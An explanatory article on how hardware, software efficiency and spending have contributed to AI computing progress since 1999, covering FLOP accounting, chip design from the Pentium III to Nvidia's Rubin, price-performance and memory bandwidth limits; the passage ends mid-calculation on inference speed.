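# Hardware and algorithmic progress in computing since 1999 and their role in AI capability

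## What hardware and algorithms contribute, and how the contributions are counted

Since 1999, engineers have built hardware that does far more arithmetic per second and per dollar, and programmers have found algorithms (step-by-step methods) that reach the same result with less arithmetic. Artificial intelligence has benefited from both, and from developers spending far more on computing for a single AI system than anyone did at the turn of the century.

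This history raises the questions of how much of the gain in what AI can do came from more computing power and how much from better algorithms and data, and whether existing machines have enough power for human-like reasoning. Human-like reasoning here means doing the range of reasoning tasks that people do, at their level and roughly their speed, whatever the internal process. The two questions are connected because, if better software accounts for much of the past gain, a given ability needs less hardware than it once seemed to, and the requirement may still be falling. Researchers disagree on both questions, and much of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

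### Computing in 1999

In 1999, a desktop computer's processor had a single core, which worked through one stream of instructions at a clock speed below one gigahertz (a billion cycles per second). That October the chip company Nvidia released the GeForce 256, a graphics card for video games, and marketed it as the world's first graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia's definition, given in the Centre for Computing History's *Nvidia releases GeForce 256*, required a single chip that could process at least 10 million polygons per second. Peddie (2021), in *Famous Graphics Chips*, traces the term to at least the 1980s. The card ran at 120 megahertz and had 32 megabytes of memory, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Launched the World’s First GPU 25 Years Ago*. Few people outside gaming paid it much attention. Some of the central ideas of modern AI were already in print. Yann LeCun and colleagues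 had published LeNet, a neural network that read handwritten digits, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published the LSTM, a network design for sequences such as text, in 1997. Also in 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that an ordinary personal computer would match the computing power of a human brain within about two decades.

### How a processor, its memory and a program interact

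A running program brings data from memory to the processor, does arithmetic on it and writes the results back. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes three limits on this process: the speed of the arithmetic, the memory bandwidth (how many bytes per second the chip can read or write) and the size of the memory. Arithmetic is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these per second.

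Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator (a chip that does many similar operations at once), has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory. It can therefore do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Whether arithmetic speed or memory speed limits a program depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it does per byte moved. Below about 295 on this chip, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time while data arrives, and a faster processor with the same memory would not help.

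Programs differ greatly in how many operations they perform per byte of data loaded. Multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the products takes about half an operation per byte. Multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers) can take hundreds, because the program uses each number many times after loading it. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which is much of why they suit accelerators so well.

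### What training and running a network cost

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for each possible next token. Training starts with random parameters. The computer runs the formula on a piece of text, a step called the forward pass, and measures how far the prediction was from the actual next token. It then works backwards through the formula to find how a small change in each parameter would alter that error, and shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats these steps over billions or trillions of tokens. Running the finished model, called inference, needs only the forward pass, and the parameters stay fixed.

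The cost is easy to estimate. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, notes in its own accounting. That makes two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because every layer of the network needs two calculations of the same size: How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs, which the layer before it needs in turn. Two plus four gives the rule that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used and that most later work has kept:

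training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute per token ≈ 2 × parameters

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) lists 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens as a good use of a computing budget. Training a model of that size needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. One H100 would take 34 hours at its peak speed, or about three and a half days at a more realistic 40% of peak. After training, producing one token takes 2 billion operations, or two microseconds of arithmetic at peak speed. But if the model serves a single user, the chip must also read all the parameters for each token. At two bytes per parameter, that takes about 600 microseconds, roughly 300 times as long as the arithmetic.

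The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a Transformer (the design behind today's language models) relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that in a large model it equals the rest of the computation only at around 64,000 tokens, so for most training the omission is small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the rule on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The rule gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, against 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

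A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those belong in the formula. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then trains on how well they scored, requires extra forward passes. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass to generate each token and one to run a reference model over it, on top of the usual six operations per parameter. If the two models are the same size, the total is ten operations per parameter.

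When a developer keeps the parameter count secret, an outsider can estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of peak speed achieved. Erben and colleagues put that fraction at 20% to 60% for language models. The result is generally within a factor of two of an estimate based on the parameter count.

### Software efficiency and effective compute

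These formulas count operations regardless of what the operations achieve. Researchers account for the quality of the method by measuring its software efficiency, which is higher when the method needs less training compute to reach a given capability. Many papers call growth in software efficiency "algorithmic progress". The research organisation Epoch AI considers this name something of a misnomer, because better training data also reduces the compute needed and may account for most of the gain.

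The size of a single improvement is its compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give a recipe for it:

1. Train a model without the improvement, using compute C as well as possible, and measure its performance.
2. Do the same with the improvement, again with compute C.
3. Work out how much compute, C′, the unimproved method would need to match that better performance.
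4. Divide C′ by C.

If an old method needs five times as much compute to match a new one's performance, the new method's efficiency gain is 5. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency relative to a reference method. A training run of 10²⁴ operations with a method five times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training compute is itself a product of what the developer spends and how many operations each dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, combines the terms in this way, and the result is an identity that holds by definition:

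effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × software efficiency

Distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, complicates measures of efficiency. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute, an apparent thirtyfold gain. But the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, without which the smaller one could not have existed. Distillation also does nothing to improve the largest models.

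### From factors to shares

Suppose that over some period spending per model grew 1,000-fold, operations per dollar tenfold and software efficiency 100-fold (invented numbers). Effective compute grew by the product, a factor of one million. The factors multiply, so adding them up and taking percentages would be meaningless. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

| Factor | Growth | Powers of ten | Share |
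|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1,000× | 3 | 50% |
| Operations per dollar | 10× | 1 | 17% |
| Software efficiency | 100× | 2 | 33% |
| Effective compute | 1,000,000× | 6 | 100% |

This way of dividing credit gives every tenfold gain the same credit, whatever its source. Splitting a factor into several smaller steps doesn't change its total credit.

People often confuse hardware with compute. In this table, compute is the first two rows combined, or two-thirds of the total, while better hardware alone is only 17%. Better hardware is also the smaller part of compute growth in the real figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year and that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch has measured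 directly since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) apply the same arithmetic to software in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. For 2014 to 2023, they extrapolate a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms and data and a roughly millionfold growth in physical compute. These are 4.3 and 6 powers of ten respectively, so physical compute accounts for 58% of the total, which they round to "slightly under two-thirds".

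These are all shares of effective compute. Shares of performance are harder to calculate because performance may not rise evenly with each tenfold increase in effective compute. When it doesn't, the credit due to a factor depends on which other factors are already in place. Ho and colleagues therefore also use Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and gives each one its average contribution.

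### Why a share needs a reference method and a scale

Software efficiency often can't be represented by a single number, as it is in the identity, because some improvements are scale-dependent. Their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used.

The share of progress credited to algorithms depends on whether their savings are measured at the old model's performance or the new one's. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10¹⁸ operations using an old method and, ten years later, a better model with 10²² operations using a new method. Physical compute has grown by a factor of 10⁴. The new method could match the old model with 10¹⁷ operations, a tenfold saving. The old method would need 10²⁵ operations to match the new model, so the saving there is a thousandfold. Measured in powers of ten, algorithms account for 20% of the progress (one of five) in the first case and 43%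 (three of seven) in the second. Both figures are correct, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that people often conflate the two measures.

The choice of reference can matter even more, which is why *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute. Its example is a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, all of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. An ordinary Transformer would need about twice the compute to match any one of them, so the gain over it stays at two from year to year and measured progress is zero. LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows, so the gain over them rises, by about 63% a year in the paper's extrapolation. This rise comes entirely from larger training runs, since the design stays the same. It can't be credited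 to the Transformer or to compute alone, because neither would have produced the gain without the other.

The measured contribution of an algorithm also depends on the test. In a review by Davidson and colleagues, training a model to follow instructions was worth more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute on a test of instruction-following, more than a 130-fold increase on some other language tests, and nothing on many others. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reports that in image recognition, the estimated time for the compute requirement to halve can differ tenfold depending on the target level of performance. The share of progress due to algorithms can therefore be stated only for a specified baseline method, amount of compute, and task.

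### The kinds of evidence

Published estimates make these choices differently, often with little explanation. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates yearly gains of 16- to 60-fold, compared with about threefold in Ho and colleagues' work. It uses later models, includes improvements made after the main training run, and tracks the least compute any model had needed so far to reach a given level. Even estimates that agree can be hard to interpret. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three in which the compute requirement halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is a statistical fit, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is based on falling prices, which don't necessarily track training compute.

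Records of chip speed, energy use and price span decades and provide the operations-per-dollar term, but they do not cover software. Running old and new programs on old and new machines separates hardware from software most cleanly, though only for problems that both generations of program can attempt. For AI, statistical studies of past models cover long periods and many systems, but better methods and bigger budgets tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. Controlled training experiments can isolate the effect of one change, usually at a small scale. Repeating an earlier result for less money measures the total saving on that result, but further analysis is needed to divide the saving between hardware and software.

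Judging whether existing machines are powerful enough for human-like reasoning requires other evidence. Calculations can show what a modern system would have required on earlier computers. Estimates of the brain's computing power provide a very uncertain benchmark in FLOP/s, and arguments from physical limits are meant to establish a ceiling on what present hardware can do. The most direct evidence is the performance of running systems. If a system does a task on a given machine, that machine is powerful enough for the task, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, since better software might succeed on the same chips.

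## Processors since 1999: measured speed, efficiency and price

A processor is a set of circuits built from transistors, tiny electrical switches that manufacturers etch into silicon. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, so the same program ran faster on each new chip. Shrinking transistors stopped bringing these gains around 2005, and the design of today's AI chips is largely a response to that change.

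### Why clock speeds rose and then stopped

A transistor uses energy each time it switches, because it has to charge or discharge a small electrical capacitance. The power that goes into switching is

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

where the frequency is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. With a factor of 0.7, one generation of shrinking has these effects:

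- The area per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old value.
- Capacitance falls to 0.7.
- The switching delay falls to 0.7, so the clock can run 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as fast.
- Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49.

Under Dennard scaling, each new generation of transistors uses half the power and half the area of the last, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off as much heat as before. The manufacturer can fit twice as many transistors, each about 40% faster, on a chip of the same size without making it harder to cool. Intel's Pentium III ran at 500 megahertz when it came out in February 1999, and by the end of 2004 the company was selling a 3.8-gigahertz desktop processor.

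By about 2005, leakage current kept engineers from lowering the supply voltage much further. A transistor turns on when its input passes a threshold voltage, but a little current leaks through even below the threshold. To lower the supply voltage without slowing the chip, engineers must lower the threshold too, and every tenth of a volt off the threshold raises the leakage roughly tenfold. If the voltage stays fixed in the formula while everything else scales as before, power per transistor is 0.7 × 1 × 1.43 = 1.0. Each transistor then uses as much power as its predecessor in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Even if the clock speed is also fixed, power per transistor falls only to 0.7 while the area falls to 0.49, so the heat per square millimetre still rises with every generation. Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 because of this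 problem, and desktop clock speeds have since stayed at a few gigahertz.

As transistors kept shrinking, more fit on a chip, and designers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, so by the same formula, power rises with roughly the cube of the clock speed. Two cores at 80% of the original speed and voltage use 2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02 times the power of one core at full speed, and can do 1.6 times the arithmetic.

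A program benefits from multiple cores only if its work is divided between them. If a tenth of the work must happen in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Much ordinary software gained little from extra cores, but neural networks gained a great deal because they rely on large matrix multiplications, which consist of many sums that don't depend on one another.

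Gains in energy efficiency slowed as well. In 2010, Jonathan Koomey found that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s, a trend now called Koomey's law. In 2016, he and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data and found a doubling time of about 2.6 years after 2000. Over a decade, the first rate gives an 83-fold improvement and the second a 14-fold one. These rates are averages over many machines, and some product lines have improved faster. AMD reported a 31.7-fold gain for its mobile processors between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years.

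### Chips that are mostly arithmetic

A general-purpose processor (CPU) spends little of its silicon or energy on arithmetic. It has to run any program quickly, including programs full of decisions, so it has elaborate circuits that guess which instruction comes next, reorder instructions and keep recently used data close by. The computer architect Hennessy (2026), in *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, compared how a core of Intel's Skylake CPU and Google's TPU v2, a chip for neural networks, use their area:

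| Use of silicon | Skylake core | TPU v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 21% | 39% |
| Control | 30% | 2% |
| Memory or cache | 33% | 44% |
| Memory management | 12% | – |
| Interfaces to other chips | – | 15% |
| Other | 4% | – |

The comparison slightly favors the CPU. A complete CPU also includes interfaces and shared cache outside its cores, so arithmetic takes up less than 21% of the whole chip.

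The imbalance is greater in energy than in area. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), according to a list of typical energy figures that Hennessy reproduces. Fetching, decoding and scheduling one instruction on a CPU that runs several at once takes 20 to 40 picojoules. If each instruction performs a single multiplication, about 95% or more of the total energy goes to handling the instruction. If one instruction multiplies 32 pairs of numbers, the overhead falls to about one picojoule per multiplication, and if it multiplies thousands, the overhead is close to zero.

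GPUs already worked this way in 1999 because drawing a picture means doing the same short calculation for every pixel. A graphics chip therefore has many simple arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different data. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for writing non-graphics programs for these units. Researchers could then train neural networks on hardware whose development the games market had funded.

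Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), which dates from 2015, gives up more flexibility to do more arithmetic. Its core is a systolic array, a design that H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson published in the late 1970s. In a grid of 128 × 128 small units, for example, each unit holds one number from a matrix. Input numbers enter at the left edge and move one unit to the right each clock tick. Each unit multiplies its current input by its stored number, adds the product to a running total from the unit above, and sends the new total to the unit below. Finished sums come out at the bottom. Once the grid is full, it does 16,384 multiplications and as many additions per tick, although only 128 new inputs enter. The individual multiplications need no separate instructions, and the intermediate totals never go back to memory.

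Nvidia added its own matrix units, called tensor cores, to its GPUs. Its newest data-centre GPU, Rubin, has 896, four in each of its 224 processing blocks. GPUs are still easier than TPUs to program for irregular work, but for neural networks the two designs have converged on large blocks of multipliers with as little other circuitry as possible.

### Smaller numbers

Using fewer bits for each number saves more energy. Scientific programs usually store a number in 64 bits and graphics programs in 32. A multiplier circuit works a bit like long multiplication, where doubling the number of digits quadruples the number of small products. Halving the number of bits therefore saves more than half of the energy of a multiplication. In Hennessy's list, a 32-bit multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules and a 16-bit one uses 1.1.

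Neural networks tolerate heavily rounded numbers because each output is a sum of many products, and the rounding errors partly cancel. The current extreme is a 4-bit format in which a number can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, makes this usable by storing a shared scale for each group of 16 numbers, so that groups of tiny values and groups of large ones can both use the full range. Including the scale, each number takes about 4.5 bits.

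Designers now focus mostly on the narrow formats, so a new chip's speedup differs from format to format. The peak speeds below come from Nvidia's June 2026 data sheet for Rubin. The changes are relative to Blackwell, the previous generation. *Vera Rubin*, by the chip analysts Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), gives the changes in the first three rows, and a comparison by Nvidia gives those in the last two.

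| Number format | Rubin's peak, quadrillion operations per second | Change from Blackwell | Peak × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 35 | 3.5× | 140 |
| 8-bit | 17.5 | 3.5× | 140 |
| 16-bit | 4 | 1.6× | 64 |
| 32-bit, outside the matrix units | 0.13 | 1.6× | 4.2 |
| 64-bit, outside the matrix units | 0.033 | 0.8× | 2.1 |

Nvidia's peak speed for this kind of 64-bit arithmetic, which some physics simulations need, has fallen slightly. It was 34 trillion operations per second on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, then 40 trillion on Blackwell and 33 trillion on Rubin. Nvidia argues that memory limits the speed of such simulations anyway, and offers a partial substitute in which the matrix units imitate 64-bit multiplication with several passes of lower-precision arithmetic. AMD, its main rival in GPUs, sells a separate chip with full 64-bit hardware, the MI430X. PCQuest's *AMD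 challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* (2026) reports that AMD tested 47 configurations of scientific programs and benchmarks and found limits to Nvidia's method.

Nvidia advertises Rubin at 50 quadrillion operations per second, more than any figure in the table. That number assumes sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by values at or near zero. Very few developers used an earlier form of sparsity, which required them to remove half of a model's parameters in a fixed pattern and retrain it. Rubin instead selects the values to skip while the model runs. Chu and colleagues note that many engineers doubt this will work well. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia showed test scores at the August 2026 conference that stayed close to the ordinary ones when sparsity was used, though these were the company's own measurements.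 The dense figure of 35 quadrillion, which does not assume sparsity, is safer for comparisons with older chips.

### From a Pentium III to a Rubin

Nvidia's Rubin is the newest accelerator shipping in large numbers in late 2026. Its first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). By 1 December Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs, according to Park (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. AMD's MI455X is rated at a 4-bit peak of 40 quadrillion operations per second, and Google's TPU 8t and 8i have peaks of 12.6 and 10.1 quadrillion. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* (2026) listed both TPUs as "coming soon", and Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing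 TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, announced two more versions, making four in a year.

The 500-megahertz Pentium III is a reasonable starting point for 1999. Its vector instructions could do four 32-bit operations per clock cycle, for a peak of 2 billion per second. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin has 224 processing blocks, each of which does 32,768 four-bit multiply-and-add steps per cycle at 2.38 gigahertz. If each step counts as two operations, Rubin's peak is 35 quadrillion four-bit operations per second, which is 17.5 million times the Pentium III's 32-bit peak.

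That total divides into four factors. The last column gives each one's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | From | To | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 0.5 GHz | 2.38 GHz | 4.8× | 9% |
| More 32-bit operations per cycle | 4 | about 55,000 | 13,700× | 57% |
| Matrix units working on 16-bit numbers | 0.13 quadrillion/s | 4 quadrillion/s | 31× | 21% |
| 4-bit numbers in place of 16-bit | 4 quadrillion/s | 35 quadrillion/s | 8.75× | 13% |

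Clock speed contributed least, and Rubin's clock is slower than that of a 2004 desktop processor. Parallel hardware contributed most. The matrix units in the third factor are fast partly because their inputs are narrow, and the data sheet gives no clean way to separate the two effects. For the fourth factor, cutting the width of the numbers to a quarter raised the speed almost ninefold. The narrower numbers would give a factor of four if the chip handled the same number of bits per second in both formats. The rest comes from a decision to double the width of Rubin's matrix units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers only.

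The parallel units take up chip area and draw power, so area and power are not further factors to multiply in. The Pentium III had 9.5 million transistors on roughly 130 square millimetres and drew up to about 28 watts. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, each around 800 square millimetres, which is near the largest size that can be manufactured. It draws up to 2,300 watts. Its transistor count is about 35,000 times the Pentium III's, with a factor of 12 from using more silicon and about 2,900 from packing the transistors more densely.

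The transistor count per processor doubled every 1.8 years, slightly faster than the traditional pace of Moore's law. Density doubled only about every 2.4 years, and the industry made up the difference by selling much bigger chips. Rubin also does about 500 times as many operations per second per transistor as the Pentium III. The faster clock accounts for less than a factor of five, and the remaining hundredfold comes from the reduced control circuitry and smaller multipliers described above.

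Energy efficiency depends even more on the choice of format. At 32 bits, Rubin does about 800 times as many operations per joule as the Pentium, a doubling every 2.8 years, which is close to Koomey's slower rate. With 4-bit operations, the gain is about 210,000-fold, a doubling every 1.5 years, which is close to the rate before the slowdown of 2000. Both figures slightly understate Rubin's gain because its power figure includes its memory. Neural networks avoided most of the slowdown by using less precise numbers, which programs that need 32-bit arithmetic could not do.

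Much of the latest generation's gain in speed came from using more power. Chu and colleagues break down Rubin's 3.5-fold advantage in peak 4-bit speed over the GB200, a Blackwell chip, into 1.4 times as many processing blocks, matrix units twice as wide and a clock 25% faster. Maximum power rose from 1,000–1,400 watts to 2,300 watts, so peak 4-bit operations per joule improved by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1. At 16 bits, speed rose by a factor of only 1.6, and Rubin at full power does no more operations per joule than the GB200.

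The gains from lowering precision also can't continue for long. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two remain before a number is a single bit. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) explains that Rubin can already store a model's parameters as 3-bit codes that point to entries in a small table. Rubin converts them to 8-bit numbers before multiplying, so this saves memory and data traffic but doesn't reduce the work of multiplying. Hennessy judges that chip designers have largely used up the easy gains from specialisation.

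### What a dollar buys

Faster chips have also become more expensive, so the best single measure for the economics of AI is price-performance, the computing speed bought per inflation-adjusted dollar. The earlier figure of 1.49-fold growth a year comes from a study by Epoch AI. It covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and it weights them by sales, because a brilliant chip that nobody can buy does little for the industry. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the calculation is

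price-performance = total (speed × units sold) ÷ total (price × units sold)

The speed in this formula is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Speed per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second to 1.4 trillion. A fitted exponential gives growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

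Growth was uneven. Price-performance rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still purchasing the H100 and related chips, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The twelve quarters include only one full change of generation, so the 49% figure depends heavily on the start and end dates. But a longer comparison supports it. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, sold from 2025, has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also 49% a year.

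Multiplying by the bit width is meant to stop manufacturers from inflating the figures by using formats with fewer bits. A chip that does four times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. This understates progress for developers whose models work just as well in 4 bits, since they do get four times the output, and overstates it for others. Rubin would score 140 on its 4-bit speed, 3.5 times as much as the GB200, but it is only 1.6 times as fast for training in 16 bits. In the table of formats above, Rubin's score at 16 bits is less than half its 4-bit score, and 64-bit users see no gain.

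Peak speeds also leave out memory bandwidth, networking and software quality. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its owner $3.57 an hour, including power and buildings, against $1.84 for a GB200. Rubin's peak speed is 3.5 times the GB200's, so it should do about 1.8 times as many 4-bit operations per dollar. When running the language model DeepSeek R1, they find that Rubin produces text at about two-thirds of the GB200's cost if each user receives up to 100 tokens per second, and at about a third if each receives 200 or more. The gain per dollar is therefore smaller than peak speeds imply for slow service and larger for fast service. The Rubin data came from CoreWeave, a cloud company that tested a pre-production machine, and Ibarra and colleagues had not verified them. They also note that Nvidia's advertised tenfold gain per megawatt compares Rubin with a GB200 running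 2025 software. Newer software had greatly improved the GB200's performance by July 2026.

AMD's results also suggest that a higher advertised peak doesn't guarantee a higher measured speed. PCQuest reports that AMD, in its own laboratory, measured up to 30% more text per second from its MI455X than Nvidia had published for Rubin on the same model. Rubin's advertised peak is 25% higher than the MI455X's. Neither company ran the other's machine under the same conditions, so the test doesn't settle which chip is faster.

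Prices are as hard to compare as speeds. Epoch AI uses what customers pay for Nvidia's chips, which includes Nvidia's profit, but what Google and Amazon pay to have their own chips made. Partly for that reason, Google's TPU v6e appears to offer more than three times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB200. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the autumn of 2026, so a price cut could considerably improve its chips' measured performance per dollar with no change in technology.

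Prices can also rise. The study assigns most chips a single price throughout, and its series stops at the end of 2025, before demand pushed rents up during 2026. Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay as much as twice their original rate, according to Observer. A customer paying double gets half as many operations per dollar from the same chips.

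## Memory and the cost of moving data

A chip reaches its peak speed only if every number is already at the arithmetic units when they need it. The chip has to fetch those numbers from memory first, and since well before 1999 engineers have sped up fetching far less than arithmetic.

### Small fast memories and large slow ones

No single kind of memory is large, fast and cheap, so computers combine several. Registers hold a few numbers beside the arithmetic circuits. Caches, on the same chip, hold up to a few hundred megabytes. Both use SRAM, which needs six or more transistors for each bit. Main memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge behind a single transistor. DRAM is much denser and cheaper than SRAM, but it sits on separate chips, further from the processor.

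Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM in a different package. Manufacturers stack several DRAM chips, run wires vertically through the stack, and place it next to the processor on a thin layer of silicon. HBM gets its speed from a large number of fairly slow wires, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking Down The AI Memory Wall* explains.

Besides capacity and bandwidth, every memory has a latency, which is the wait between a request and the first byte. HBM has about 15 times the bandwidth per channel of ordinary memory modules, but its latency is similar or slightly worse. Accelerators compensate for latency by requesting data long before they need it. If the latency is half a microsecond and the bandwidth is 7.37 trillion bytes per second, about 3.7 million bytes must be in transit at any moment to use all of it. Requesting data early can't make up for too little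 bandwidth, because a chip can't receive bytes faster than the wires carry them.

Distance also costs energy. The list of typical energy figures used above for multiplications also covers memory:

| Action | Energy, picojoules |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 16-bit numbers | 1.1 |
| Read a register | 6 |
| Read the first, second or third level of cache | 10, 20 or 100 |
| Read off-chip DRAM | 1,300–2,600 |

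One DRAM access uses over a thousand times as much energy as one multiplication. But each access brings in 64 bits, enough for four 16-bit numbers, and HBM needs only about a quarter of the energy. With both factors included, fetching one number still uses as much energy as roughly 75 to 150 multiplications. A chip that uses each number only once therefore spends nearly all its energy moving data.

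### The memory wall

In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall". Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in cache and gets the other 20% from DRAM. If each DRAM fetch takes more than five clock cycles, fetching adds up to an average of more than one cycle per item (0.2 × 5 = 1). A processor that handles one item per cycle then has to wait for memory, and faster arithmetic won't help.

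In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared the growth of arithmetic speed and data-transfer speed, using the late-1990s system behind LeNet's published training requirements as their baseline. Over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose about 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips 30-fold. The amount of arithmetic a machine could do per byte from memory therefore grew about 600-fold.

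Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years, which widens the gap between them about fourfold per decade. At the rates in Gholami and colleagues' work, the gap widens more than twentyfold. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from the roughly tenfold gain from using matrix units with 16-bit numbers, which Epoch AI estimated separately.

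### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to work out which limit applies to a program:

speed reached = the smaller of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

This formula's graph of speed against arithmetic intensity slopes up to a flat roof. The corner is where arithmetic intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth, the same calculation that gave 295 operations per byte for the H100. The formula assumes that the chip fetches data and calculates at the same time. If it can only alternate, the program takes up to twice as long.

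Successive generations of Google's TPU show how the corner has moved. The last column is the peak divided by the bandwidth.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Memory, GB | Threshold, operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 46 | 600 | 16 | 77 |
| TPU v3 | 123 | 900 | 32 | 137 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 1,228 | 32 | 224 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 2,765 | 96 | 166 |
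| TPU v7 | 2,300 | 7,370 | 192 | 312 |

From TPU v2 to v7, peak speed rose 50-fold and memory bandwidth 12-fold, so a program now has to do about four times as much arithmetic with each byte to keep the chip busy. This requirement fell only once, between v4 and v5p, when Google more than doubled the bandwidth but raised the speed by only two-thirds. Designers can therefore hold off the memory bottleneck for a generation by spending more on memory.

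To keep chips busy, a program must do many more operations per byte when data travels between chips than when each chip reads from its own memory. This matters because the largest models don't fit on one chip. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a matrix multiplication split between two TPU v5e chips. The link between them carries 45 billion bytes per second in each direction, about an eighteenth of the rate at which each chip reads from its own memory. To keep both chips busy, the program must do about 4,400 operations for every byte it sends over the link.

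### One user and many users

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB. To produce one token, a single TPU v7 running this model has to read all 70 GB and do 140 billion operations.

bandwidth limit: 7,370 ÷ 70 ≈ 105 tokens per second

arithmetic limit: 2,300 × 10¹² ÷ (140 × 10⁹) ≈ 16,400 tokens per second

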